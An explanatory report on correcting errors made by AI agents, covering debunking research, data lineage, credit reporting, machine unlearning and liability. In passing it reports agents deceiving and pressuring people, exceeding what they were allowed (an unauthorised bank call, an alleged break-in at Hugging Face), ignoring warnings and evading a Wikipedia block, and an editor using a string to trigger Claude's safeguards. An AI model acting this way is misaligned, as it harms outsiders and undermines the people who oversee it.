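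A more recent dispute concerns false claims about science, such as those about vaccines and climate change. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, since revised, concluded that attempts to debunk such claims did not succeed on average. Its overall estimate was *d* = 0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero (*d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure combined how far a correction reduced belief, which counted as positive, with how much false belief remained, which counted as negative.

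In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) argues against averaging the belief that a correction removes with the belief that remains. He gives the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When he separated the two effects, corrections reduced belief by 0.48, and the remaining belief came to 0.39.

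In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their combined measure but give the effect of corrections alone as *d* = 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.50. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of people who get no correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who gets one. They also found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

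Both sides therefore agree that corrections help but leave some false belief. It is harder to say how much remains in a particular case. Simmons advises against quoting even his own averages, because the underlying studies differ so much. Findings about vaccines and climate change, on which many people already have firm opinions, may also not apply to something like the price of a desk, on which few people do.

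### What makes a correction work better

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. This suggests that notices like the one from Ars Technica, which mentioned only its standards, work less well. Tone seems to matter less than detail. In one study the statement cites, a correction worked equally well whether it appeared to come from an algorithm or another user.

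Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original error. They work less well when people have already seen the error several times, or when it seemed to come from a credible source. AI Village's agents created both problems by repeatedly claiming an established charity's endorsement. Correcting an error early also helps, because it leaves less time for repetition.

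A trusted messenger may not make a correction more effective. In *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), the credibility of the correction's source mattered only for participants who had been warned about misinformation beforehand. An operator can't count on customers having had such a warning, because few expect a shop's email to be false.

Explaining why the original source was unreliable may help. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* found that a correction worked best when the researchers also discredited the source. The furniture shop could do both by writing, "The desk costs €490, not €49. Our automated agent misread a spreadsheet. We have switched it off."

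### Corrections of AI-generated statements

Many AI products carry a standing warning that they make mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested one such warning in two experiments with 1,223 participants, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. People read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics that the researchers had put together from ChatGPT's output. Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", made no measurable difference to how far the article influenced them. An operator who puts a similar line at the foot of each email may therefore still need to send corrections.

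A specific correction of 77 words reduced the article's influence by *d* = 0.36 but did not eliminate it. Only participants who also read a longer warning about AI beforehand did not differ significantly from people who had never seen the misleading claims. Spearing and colleagues think the correction might have done more if it had answered each claim. Whether the article carried a human's name or ChatGPT's made no clear difference, which suggests that older research on human errors may also apply to AI-generated ones.

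A much more thorough correction had a larger effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for it. In the first study, average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level.

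This is good evidence that false beliefs from a chatbot can be reversed. But the conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came in the same session, dealt with every claim and held the participant's attention for a whole conversation. The researchers measured the change soon afterwards, so the result doesn't show how long it lasts. Few customers would sit through a corrective conversation about a desk, but an operator could offer one to somebody its agent had misled about something important.

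Operators also have to decide who should send the correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, from an expert chatbot or from a web page. Belief in the statement fell by about the same amount in all three groups, though with 40 people in each, the study could have missed a small difference. People trusted Drew more when it corrected itself (5.59 on a seven-point scale) than when the expert chatbot (4.79) or the web page (4.76) did.

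Keeping people's trust in the chatbot mainly benefits whoever runs it. Recipients of a wrong email may be better off trusting the agent less. They also don't have the friendly relationship with it that Drew built up through small talk. To the shop's customers, the €49 email came from the shop, so a correction from the owner already comes from the original source.

### Prices and accusations

A wrong price should be easier to correct than an accusation about a person or a firm. The shop sets its own prices, so customers have no reason to doubt the new figure. A subscriber who has read that Lind failed to deliver has to decide whether to believe the withdrawal, and may wonder whether Lind got it by complaining or threatening to sue.

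In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, corrections weakened positive and negative false claims to a similar extent. But the negative claims had initially changed people's attitudes more, so part of their effect remained after the correction.

Experiments on accusations against individuals have produced more encouraging results. In three experiments with about 300 people each, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, gave participants 27 statements about a man named John, including one serious accusation that a later message withdrew. When the accusation was that he had an affair with his best friend's wife or cut down his neighbours' tree, participants who read the withdrawal liked John about as much as those who had never read the accusation. When the accusation was that he had kicked his dog in the head, a small effect remained. The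 combined results were inconclusive about whether withdrawn accusations generally continue to affect how people view the accused.

Prejudice may explain some of the variation. Mickelberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a withdrawn accusation continued to harm a politician from the party that participants opposed, and a withdrawn psychiatric diagnosis continued to harm a patient. John was a stranger who was not identified with any group. A client who already thinks small joinery firms are unreliable might find it harder to forget the record about Lind.

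A vivid accusation can also influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake, an AI-made video, in which someone appeared to confess to taking a bribe or, in another version, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Of those who read a warning and accepted it, 45 to 54 per cent in each of the three experiments still used the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

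This figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary correction. The people and events were fictional, and some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story. The warning also came before the video, whereas an operator's correction comes after the error. A supplier database entry is also much less vivid than a filmed confession.

However, participants in these experiments say what they think of somebody, while Lind's clients decide whom to hire. A client with ten joiners to choose from loses nothing by avoiding Lind over a slight doubt, even if it doesn't believe the accusation. A correction that satisfies most readers could therefore still leave Lind with fewer orders.

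### A calculation for the 40 customers

None of these studies measured the whole path from a mistaken email to a customer who is no longer affected by it. The following invented figures show how the losses add up. Suppose all 40 customers read the €49 email, and five act on it before the correction arrives, for example by selling their old desk. Twenty-eight of the other 35 open the correction, but seven of those 28 remain influenced. They know the desk costs €490, but the price now seems high and they put off buying.

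| What happens to the customer | Number |
|---|---|
| Acts before the correction arrives | 5 |
| Does not act, and never opens the correction | 7 |
| Opens the correction but remains influenced | 7 |
| Opens the correction and is no longer influenced | 21 |
| Total | 40 |

The correction fully works for 21 customers, or just over half:

40 × 0.875 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 21.

If the shop waits until the next day and 20 customers have acted by then, the number falls to 12. If it writes promptly and reaches the seven who did not open the email, perhaps by phone, the number rises to about 26. All failures count equally here, although a customer who has sold a desk loses far more than one who feels €490 is expensive.

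Holding the mailing for review would have protected all 40 customers, but only if the reviewer had noticed the wrong price. A reviewer who catches such errors half the time would protect 20 customers on average, about as many as the correction does. One who catches them 13.6 per cent of the time, the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, would protect about five, though a desk priced at €49 is easier to spot than a dangerous command.

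If the shop uses both a reviewer who catches half of such errors and a prompt correction for the rest, an average of 20 + 0.5 × 21 = 30.5 customers would end up unaffected. This assumes that the shop discovers every mistake the reviewer misses. If it discovers only half of them, the average falls to about 25.

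## Whether wrong data can be removed after others have used it

Data should be easier to correct than beliefs, because a program that receives a correction can replace the old value, while a customer who reads one may still be influenced by the wrong price. The difficulty is getting the correction to every system that holds a copy and dealing with what those systems have already done with the wrong value.

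### From one API call to a trained model

In the notification plan, the furniture shop's owner found the false record about Lind within minutes. Suppose instead that nobody reads the agent's log for three months.

The rating service stores the record on the first morning. That night, a builder that subscribes to the service copies the record into its purchasing system, which rejects any firm that has delivered less than 95 per cent of its orders on time. Lind had delivered all 12 of its recorded orders on time. The false record makes that 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent, so the system rejects Lind's bid to build a staircase. A consultant then emails her clients a report that lists Lind among unreliable joiners, and a software company uses the service's data to train a model that predicts late deliveries.

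| Where the record has gone | Who could remove it or its effect | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The rating service's database | The rating service | That the record is false |
| The builder's copy | The builder | That the service has withdrawn the record, and which entry it was |
| The consultant's report | The consultant can issue a new version, but each client has the old one | Which statements relied on the record, and who received the report |
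| The rejected bid | The builder, if it has not yet hired another joiner | That the program would have accepted Lind without the record |
| The prediction model | The software company | Whether the training data included the record, and which versions of the model used it |

The shop, which alone can discover the mistake, cannot see where the record has gone.

### Lineage records

*Data lineage* is a record of which inputs a system used to produce each output. Suppose the builder's system records the reference numbers of the 13 deliveries behind Lind's score, and also records that it rejected the bid because of that score. A search for the false record's number will then find both the score and the decision, and the system can recalculate the score and reconsider the bid. Without lineage, the builder would have to recheck every score and decision made since the night it copied the data.

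Lineage is often lost when data moves between companies, because the builder's system may record only that a file came from the rating service on a certain date. The builder can avoid this by keeping the service's reference number with each record. The consultant's report is harder to trace because the words "unreliable joiners" do not show which records she relied on.

AI agents create a similar problem when they summarise what they have read and store the summary for later. *Always-On Agents* describes a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source, then restores each item only after checking what it depends on. This brought agents' exposure to invalid memories close to zero. But the method needs a complete record of what each item was derived from, and an agent that keeps only loose summaries no longer has that record. The survey also describes a benchmark that tests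 whether updates and deletions carry through to dependent entries. The scores on two of its tasks were 3 per cent and 1 per cent.

Even within a single product, a user may have to look in several places to remove a fact. According to the survey, ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

### Tombstones and correction entries

If the rating service only deletes its own record about Lind, the builder's copy remains. Many systems save time by fetching only new and changed records, so they miss deletions. The service therefore needs to send a *tombstone*, a short message that a record with a certain number no longer exists. The builder's system can process it like any other update by removing its copy and recalculating whatever depended on it.

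The service should keep the tombstone after sending it. A subscriber whose system was offline may not fetch it for weeks, and someone may later load an old file that still contains the false record. If the service still has the tombstone, it can recognise the record and refuse to store it again. The tombstone needs only the reference number, so it does not have to repeat the accusation.

Accountants correct a wrong ledger entry by adding a new one instead of erasing it. If a bookkeeper enters a payment of €500 that should have been €50, she adds a correction of −€450. The balance is then right, and an auditor can still see why it was wrong before. Keeping both entries is useful when other people have acted on the old figure.

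However, a ledger that nobody can erase is a poor place for accusations or private information. *Always-On Agents* points out that some proposed designs for agents' records block all deletion, even when a person asks for their data to be erased. One way around this is to keep the details in an ordinary database and put only a reference number in the ledger.

### A wrong stock count

Another invented case shows what these methods can repair. The furniture shop sells a lamp that a wholesaler restocks automatically. Whenever the reported count falls below 50, the wholesaler's program sends enough lamps to bring it up to 150. On Monday the shop has 120 lamps, but its agent reports 12, so the program ships 138 more at €20 each. They arrive on Wednesday, and the shop finds the mistake on Thursday. Nobody buys a lamp that week.

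| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's count in the stock report | 12 | 120 |
| Lamps the program calculates it should have sent | 138 | 0 |
| Thursday's count in the system | 150 | 258 |
| Lamps actually in the shop | 258 | 258 |
| The wholesaler's invoice | €2,760 | €2,760 |

The correction fixes the report and the calculation, but the shop still has 138 lamps it did not need and an invoice for them. The shop can return them only if the wholesaler agrees.

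The shop should add the missing 108 lamps to the current count, for the same reason that a saga cancels one seat rather than restoring an old total. If it instead entered Monday's correct count of 120, the wholesaler's program would send more lamps even though the shop still had 187 on its shelves.

A system can safely recalculate a report by itself, since anyone can recalculate it again. It should be more careful about new actions that affect outsiders. If a correction to the data means that a wholesaler's program should not have sent a shop any lamps, the program might order a van to collect them, but the shop may have planned a sale by then. It would be better for the program to flag the delivery and let a person decide.

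### Corrections in US credit reporting

American law has detailed rules for passing corrections along a chain of organisations. Lenders and other companies, which the law calls *furnishers*, send data about people's debts to credit reporting agencies, the three largest of which are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The agencies sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers, who use them to make decisions about people.

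The Fair Credit Reporting Act (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) sets out what happens when a person disputes an entry. Its section on furnishers (also on govinfo) adds duties for the companies that supplied the data.

| Event | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A regular furnisher finds its own error | The furnisher corrects it with the agency | "Promptly" |
| A person disputes an entry with an agency | The agency investigates free of charge | 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more relevant information |
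| The agency receives the dispute | The agency tells the furnisher | 5 business days |
| The furnisher confirms the error after a dispute | The furnisher tells every nationwide agency to which it sent the data | The same 30 to 45 days |
| The investigation ends | The agency tells the person the result | 5 business days |
| The agency deletes the entry | The agency tells earlier recipients of the report, but only those the person names | None stated |

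Two of the Act's rules would help someone in Lind's position. An agency must delete or correct an entry it cannot verify, so the person does not have to prove the entry false. A lender must also warn its customer in writing no later than 30 days after it first reports negative information to a nationwide agency. The warning can be vague, since a lender may send it without reporting anything and one notice can cover later reports about the same account, but it still gives people a reason to check their files. Lind received no warning, and if Lind is a company, the Act would not cover it, because the Act protects individuals.

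Corrections are least reliable in reaching people who have already read the report. In the United States, an agency has to notify them only if the subject of the report asks it to and names them, and only if they received the report within the past six months, or two years if it was for employment. Article 19 of the GDPR, by contrast, generally requires notice to recipients without a request. The American rules on corrections also do not require a lender to reconsider a loan it has already refused.

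Individuals have little power to enforce the furnisher's duty to correct errors it finds itself. The Act leaves that to federal and state officials.

### How deleted errors came back

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, had often failed to investigate them properly and had let deleted errors return (*Consent Order*, 2025). Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

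Equifax usually "suppressed" a deleted entry, hiding it from reports but keeping a trace of it in the system. The system could then recognise the entry if a furnisher sent it again. But in some cases Equifax erased the entry completely, which left nothing to check new data against.

The traces did not always work either. Equifax generally blocked a returning entry only if certain fields matched exactly or nearly exactly. When a lender sold a wrong debt to a collection company, the company could submit it again under its own name, and the system might accept it. Bulk files from furnishers also sometimes overwrote corrected data. A tombstone therefore needs to identify the underlying event as well as the record's number. For Lind, this would mean blocking any new record of the same supposed order, whoever sent it.

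Cleaning up wrong data can take much longer than fixing the error that caused it. In March 2022, a faulty code change at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates that a second programming error had created since the start of 2020.

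The other error lasted about three weeks and lowered the credit scores of more than 600,000 people by at least ten points. Equifax also sold some of the wrong figures used to calculate those scores, and other companies may have used them to calculate wrong scores of their own. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse loan terms. Recalculating a score does not change a signed loan agreement.

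### Complaints and corrections in practice

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records roughly 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, or 88 per cent of all complaints the bureau received. Of those sent to companies, 40 per cent ended with non-monetary relief, a category that includes correcting a report. Most of the rest ended with an explanation and no relief.

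Many people complain to the CFPB because they have already tried and failed to get a credit reporting agency to fix a problem. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers more than 4.6 million complaints that the bureau sent to the three big agencies between January 2024 and June 2025. In about 52 per cent of them, people complained about wrong information or a poor investigation and said they had already tried to fix the problem with the agency. In the latest months, the agencies took more than 50 days on average to respond.

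These figures do not measure how many credit reports are wrong. One person can file several complaints, and credit repair companies file many, some about accurate debts. The CFPB warns that AI agents are adding to the demands on companies and government, and argues that misuse delays legitimate complaints. Agents could therefore make corrections harder both by creating wrong records and by overloading the offices that handle disputes.

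The agencies' willingness to correct errors also seems to depend on enforcement. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the person's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025, after the Trump administration sharply cut back the CFPB's work. Equifax, which was bound by its settlement, showed no similar decline. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints and blames credit repair companies for many of the rest. A rise in bad complaints could explain part of the fall, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it, and Equifax received such complaints too.

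Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant ProPublica interviewed, had her former husband's $240,000 student loan on her file. Her credit score fell by about 85 points. She sent the agencies documents, and later a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. After nearly a year the loan was still on her file, and she sued all three agencies.

Staffing may be part of the reason for such failures, since even a law with deadlines works poorly if nobody has time to read the evidence. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million entries, or about 222,000 per worker. The company says it has since hired more.

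### Errors in Wikipedia

There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent's false entry spreading from a shared database into other organisations' copies. The nearest case is on Wikipedia, where an account named TomWikiAssist began in March 2026 to create articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on Claude.

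An editor silenced the agent for a few days by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. When the agent returned to argue on its discussion page, the string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. Editors then blocked it from that page too. They also replaced its article about a site called Long Bets with a redirect to another page, but archives still have the original.

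The Wikipedian judged that the agent caused far more drama than damage. It had broken a rule against AI-written articles, which is different from adding false information. The agent claimed that its edits cited verifiable sources, in a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The case is good evidence that volunteers can spot and remove an agent's article quickly, at least when the agent discloses that it is an AI. It doesn't show how hard it would be to remove a false statement that other websites had copied.

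404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that people paid to translate Wikipedia articles with AI introduced clear errors. Some translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others had paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Editors restricted some of the translators and introduced new policies.

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each page, so an editor who knows that a change is wrong can undo it in seconds. Finding the error takes much longer, because a translated paragraph with a swapped source looks properly referenced until somebody reads the source. A newly translated article also has no earlier good version in that language to restore.

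Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that Wikipedia adopted a policy against text generated by language models on 20 March 2026. The policy gives editors a simple reason to remove such text, but they still have to recognise it. On 19 March, editors had reported a second suspected agent that was changing a range of articles and ignoring warnings. Websites and AI developers also copy Wikipedia in bulk, and later edits to Wikipedia do not change those copies.

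### Data that has trained a model

Deleting a record from a training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, each piece of text slightly adjusts many of them, and later text adjusts the same weights again. No single weight contains the record about Lind, and nobody can simply subtract its effect, because the later adjustments depended on the earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* cites a theoretical result that exact removal after several stages of training requires the full history of those stages and their order. Many agent developers do not keep this history.

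The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record. The software company that predicts late deliveries may be able to do this overnight, because its model can be small. Retraining a large language model for one joinery firm would cost far too much. *Machine unlearning* methods try to remove the influence of chosen training data at less expense, usually by adjusting the finished model.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that models can forget selectively, but that most unlearning methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. For example, a quick method may leave traces of the data, while a more thorough one may damage information the model should retain.

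It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested several methods and compared models' answers with their internal representations. A small change near a model's output could make it fail questions about the supposedly removed material while the internal features stayed intact. The model could then relearn the material, and the amount of retraining needed depended on the type of data. In one case the forgetting seemed irreversible and did not ruin the model's other abilities, so lasting removal may be possible. But the usual tests, such as accuracy on a set of questions, could not reliably distinguish it from reversible forgetting.

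An outsider would find it even harder to check whether the data is gone. *Always-On Agents* describes attacks that recover supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing a question. It also describes work showing that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a verification test. Lind could ask a model whether Lind is a reliable firm and get a harmless answer, without learning whether the record still affects the model's other judgements.

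Agents add more places where the data can remain. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed unlearning in systems that also use stored memories, document searches and tools. They found that testing the model alone cannot show that such a system has lost the data, or that later updates will not restore it. If a purchasing agent has an old note saying that Lind failed to deliver, it can still reject Lind after its developer has removed every trace of that data from the model.

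For facts that may change, such as a supplier's record, an agent should therefore look up the current entry rather than rely on its model's training. The developer can also keep a list of withdrawn records and leave them out of the next model's training data. The rating service could prevent some of the problem by telling each firm about a new complaint and withholding it from training data for 30 days. Lind could then dispute the record before any model learned from it.

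## Whether people with no contract can find the operator and be compensated

The builder that rejected Lind's bid can delete the false record, but by then it may have hired another joiner. If the staircase would have earned Lind €10,000, Lind will want that money from the furniture shop. Unlike the desk supplier, Lind has no contract with the shop to rely on, so it must find out who ran the agent, show that the operator broke a legal duty, prove how much it lost as a result, and then collect the money.

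Failure at any step ends the claim, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Lind has a 5 per cent chance of learning about the record and who sent it, a 50 per cent chance of establishing a legal wrong, a 50 per cent chance of proving the loss and an 80 per cent chance of collecting. Its average compensation is then

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × €10,000 = €100.

A shop that cared only about what it would have to pay would spend at most €100 to prevent a €10,000 loss. That limit would rise to only €200 if a new law made every such record a legal wrong, but to €1,000 if the chance of discovery were 50 per cent.

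### Finding the operator

Once Lind learns of the record, its source is easy to find because the rating service knows that the shop sent it. Scott Shambaugh had only an account name. He asked the operator to come forward by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name. That is enough to start a conversation, but nobody can collect damages from an operator they know only by an account name.

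In the United States, a person harmed by an AI agent can sue its unknown operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to hand over what it knows about the account. Judges often want to see some evidence for the claim first, because companies also use such suits to unmask their critics. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The IP address may lead to a rented server or to an internet provider that has already deleted its records. The claimant has to pay a lawyer during the search and may still not find the operator.

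Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to their operators in advance through *identity binding*. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company, then ties it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry ties a number plate to a car's owner. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

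Another proposal is an *agent ID*, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It would help when an agent harms people on several platforms or divides a task among other agents it creates. The login tokens that agents use today work for only one service, and IP addresses can change or be shared by several people. An ID tied to a verified operator would also reveal when one agent poses as several people, as an agent did in the AI Security Institute's tests to put pressure on a maintainer.

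Shambaugh wants agents to be traceable because criticism cannot correct them as it corrected Ars Technica. The agent, he writes, is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". He calls for laws on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms would have to enforce. MJ Rathbun's operator did come forward, but anonymously, so critics still had nobody to hold to account.

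### Privacy and agents on private machines

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. Suppose an employee uses an agent to publish evidence that her employer is dumping chemicals. If the employer can get her name from the intermediary just by alleging defamation, she may decide not to publish. The intermediary should therefore release names only on strict conditions, such as a court order. It would still hold a list of who runs which agent, and thieves would want that list. Someone could also run an agent under a stolen ID, and anyone the agent harmed would then pursue the wrong person.

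Agents on private machines are harder to control or trace. The large AI companies can refuse service to a customer, but as Shambaugh points out, that doesn't stop people from running open models on their own computers. Users who control the software can also strip identifying data from its output.

The better place to check identity is probably the service through which the agent reaches other people, such as a code-sharing site, an email provider or a bank. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the non-profit EqualAI, describes an agent that called a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. Schwab's chief executive said his company was blocking unvetted outside agents, and JPMorgan Chase's said the bank would not let them in.

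A bank can require visitors to identify themselves, but Shambaugh could not stop an agent from writing about him on its own website. A site that requires IDs only from agents has to be able to recognise them. If it can't tell an agent from a person, it must either let the agent through or demand identification from everybody, including the whistleblower. Identity checks will therefore work best on operators like the furniture shop, which uses its own accounts and does not want to hide, and worst on people who set out to do harm.

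### Defamation by an agent's post

A person can sue for defamation without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else. The record about Lind seems to meet this description, because whether a firm delivered an order is a question of fact. Much of the attack on Shambaugh consisted of accusations of prejudice and gatekeeping, which a court might treat as opinion, and American law protects opinions much more strongly than false statements of fact.

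In the United States, a private person generally also has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The law does not recognise an agent as knowing anything, so the court would have to look at its operator. The operator of MJ Rathbun denied having ordered or read the attack. Even if that is true, a claimant could argue that it was careless to let an agent publish material about named people without review. The argument is stronger for the period after the agent reported the bad reaction, because the operator then had a reason to read the post and left it up.

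In May 2025, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the first American cases about a chatbot's false statement. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised that this was untrue and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen the product's warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was harmed.

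The operator of an agent that publishes a post or files a record would have a weaker defence. Readers of a supplier database, for example, have seen no chatbot warning, and they subscribe because they expect to rely on the database's entries. But courts do not yet seem to have decided a stranger's defamation claim over something an agent published on its own initiative.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

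Lind could also argue that the shop was careless. Under California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A court would ask whether the shop did what a reasonable operator would have done, such as checking each name against its orders before sending a complaint about a supplier.

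Lind lost only money, and courts in many countries limit negligence claims for *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

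The usual reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious end. If Lind loses a staircase job, its timber merchant sells less wood and its apprentice loses overtime. A court that let Lind sue would have to explain why the merchant and the apprentice could not.

There are exceptions, especially for careless statements, but they often protect the person who relied on the statement. That would be the builder, who may be happy with another joiner. German law comes closer to Lind's case. Section 824 of the Civil Code makes people liable for spreading a false factual claim that endangers somebody's credit or livelihood if they should have known it was false. It excuses a speaker who did not know the claim was false if the speaker or the recipient had a legitimate interest in the communication. The shop could argue that subscribers to a supplier-rating service have such an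 interest.

### Unwanted email

Spam law helps even fewer strangers. The American CAN-SPAM Act mainly covers commercial email. It requires honest headers and a way to opt out, but not the recipient's prior consent. Regulators, states and internet providers can sue under it, but ordinary recipients cannot. The thank-you email to Rob Pike advertised nothing, so most of the Act's rules would not have applied.

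EU rules generally require a company to get consent before it sends marketing email to individuals, with an exception for a shop that emails its own customers about similar products. The furniture shop's mailing might meet that exception. Other laws would govern the wrong price.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

An operator might try to avoid all these claims by arguing that the agent, rather than the operator, caused the harm. Air Canada made a similar argument after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. His relationship with the airline as a customer helped his claim.

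Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems with different levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily includes an email agent.

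Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and the statute's wording supports this. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If California law applied to the furniture shop, the owner could not blame the agent, but she could still argue that nobody would have foreseen a mix-up between two joiners, or that the rating service should have checked the complaint. Lind would still have to overcome the rule on pure economic loss, because the statute removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

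### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of damage even if it was not careless. Only individuals can claim, and free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

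The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume the defect or the causal link when proof is too difficult. These powers could matter a great deal to someone injured by an agent whose logs are on the developer's servers. However, the list of losses that can be compensated does not include most of what agents have done to outsiders so far.

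| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A family's deleted photographs | Yes, as destroyed data |
| A company's corrupted customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Lind's lost staircase job | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Disclosure of a private message | Not by itself |

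The Directive is also aimed at manufacturers. An operator who only uses an agent is not liable under it, but one who substantially modifies the product may count as a manufacturer. National laws on negligence and defamation still apply.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, but later withdrew it. In October, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for a new attempt with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

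### California's suit against OpenAI

In the most prominent current case over agents' actions against an outsider, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This matters because foreseeability is one of the points that Assembly Bill 316 still lets defendants dispute.

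Bonta relies on California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is a condition that endangers the community at large. He argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He wants the court to stop the unfair practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

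OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If Bonta wins, the suit could make OpenAI change its behaviour, but Hugging Face might still not recover what it spent. Civil penalties go to public funds. Restitution under California's unfair competition law generally returns money that the defendant obtained from people, and OpenAI never received the fees that Hugging Face paid to forensic specialists.

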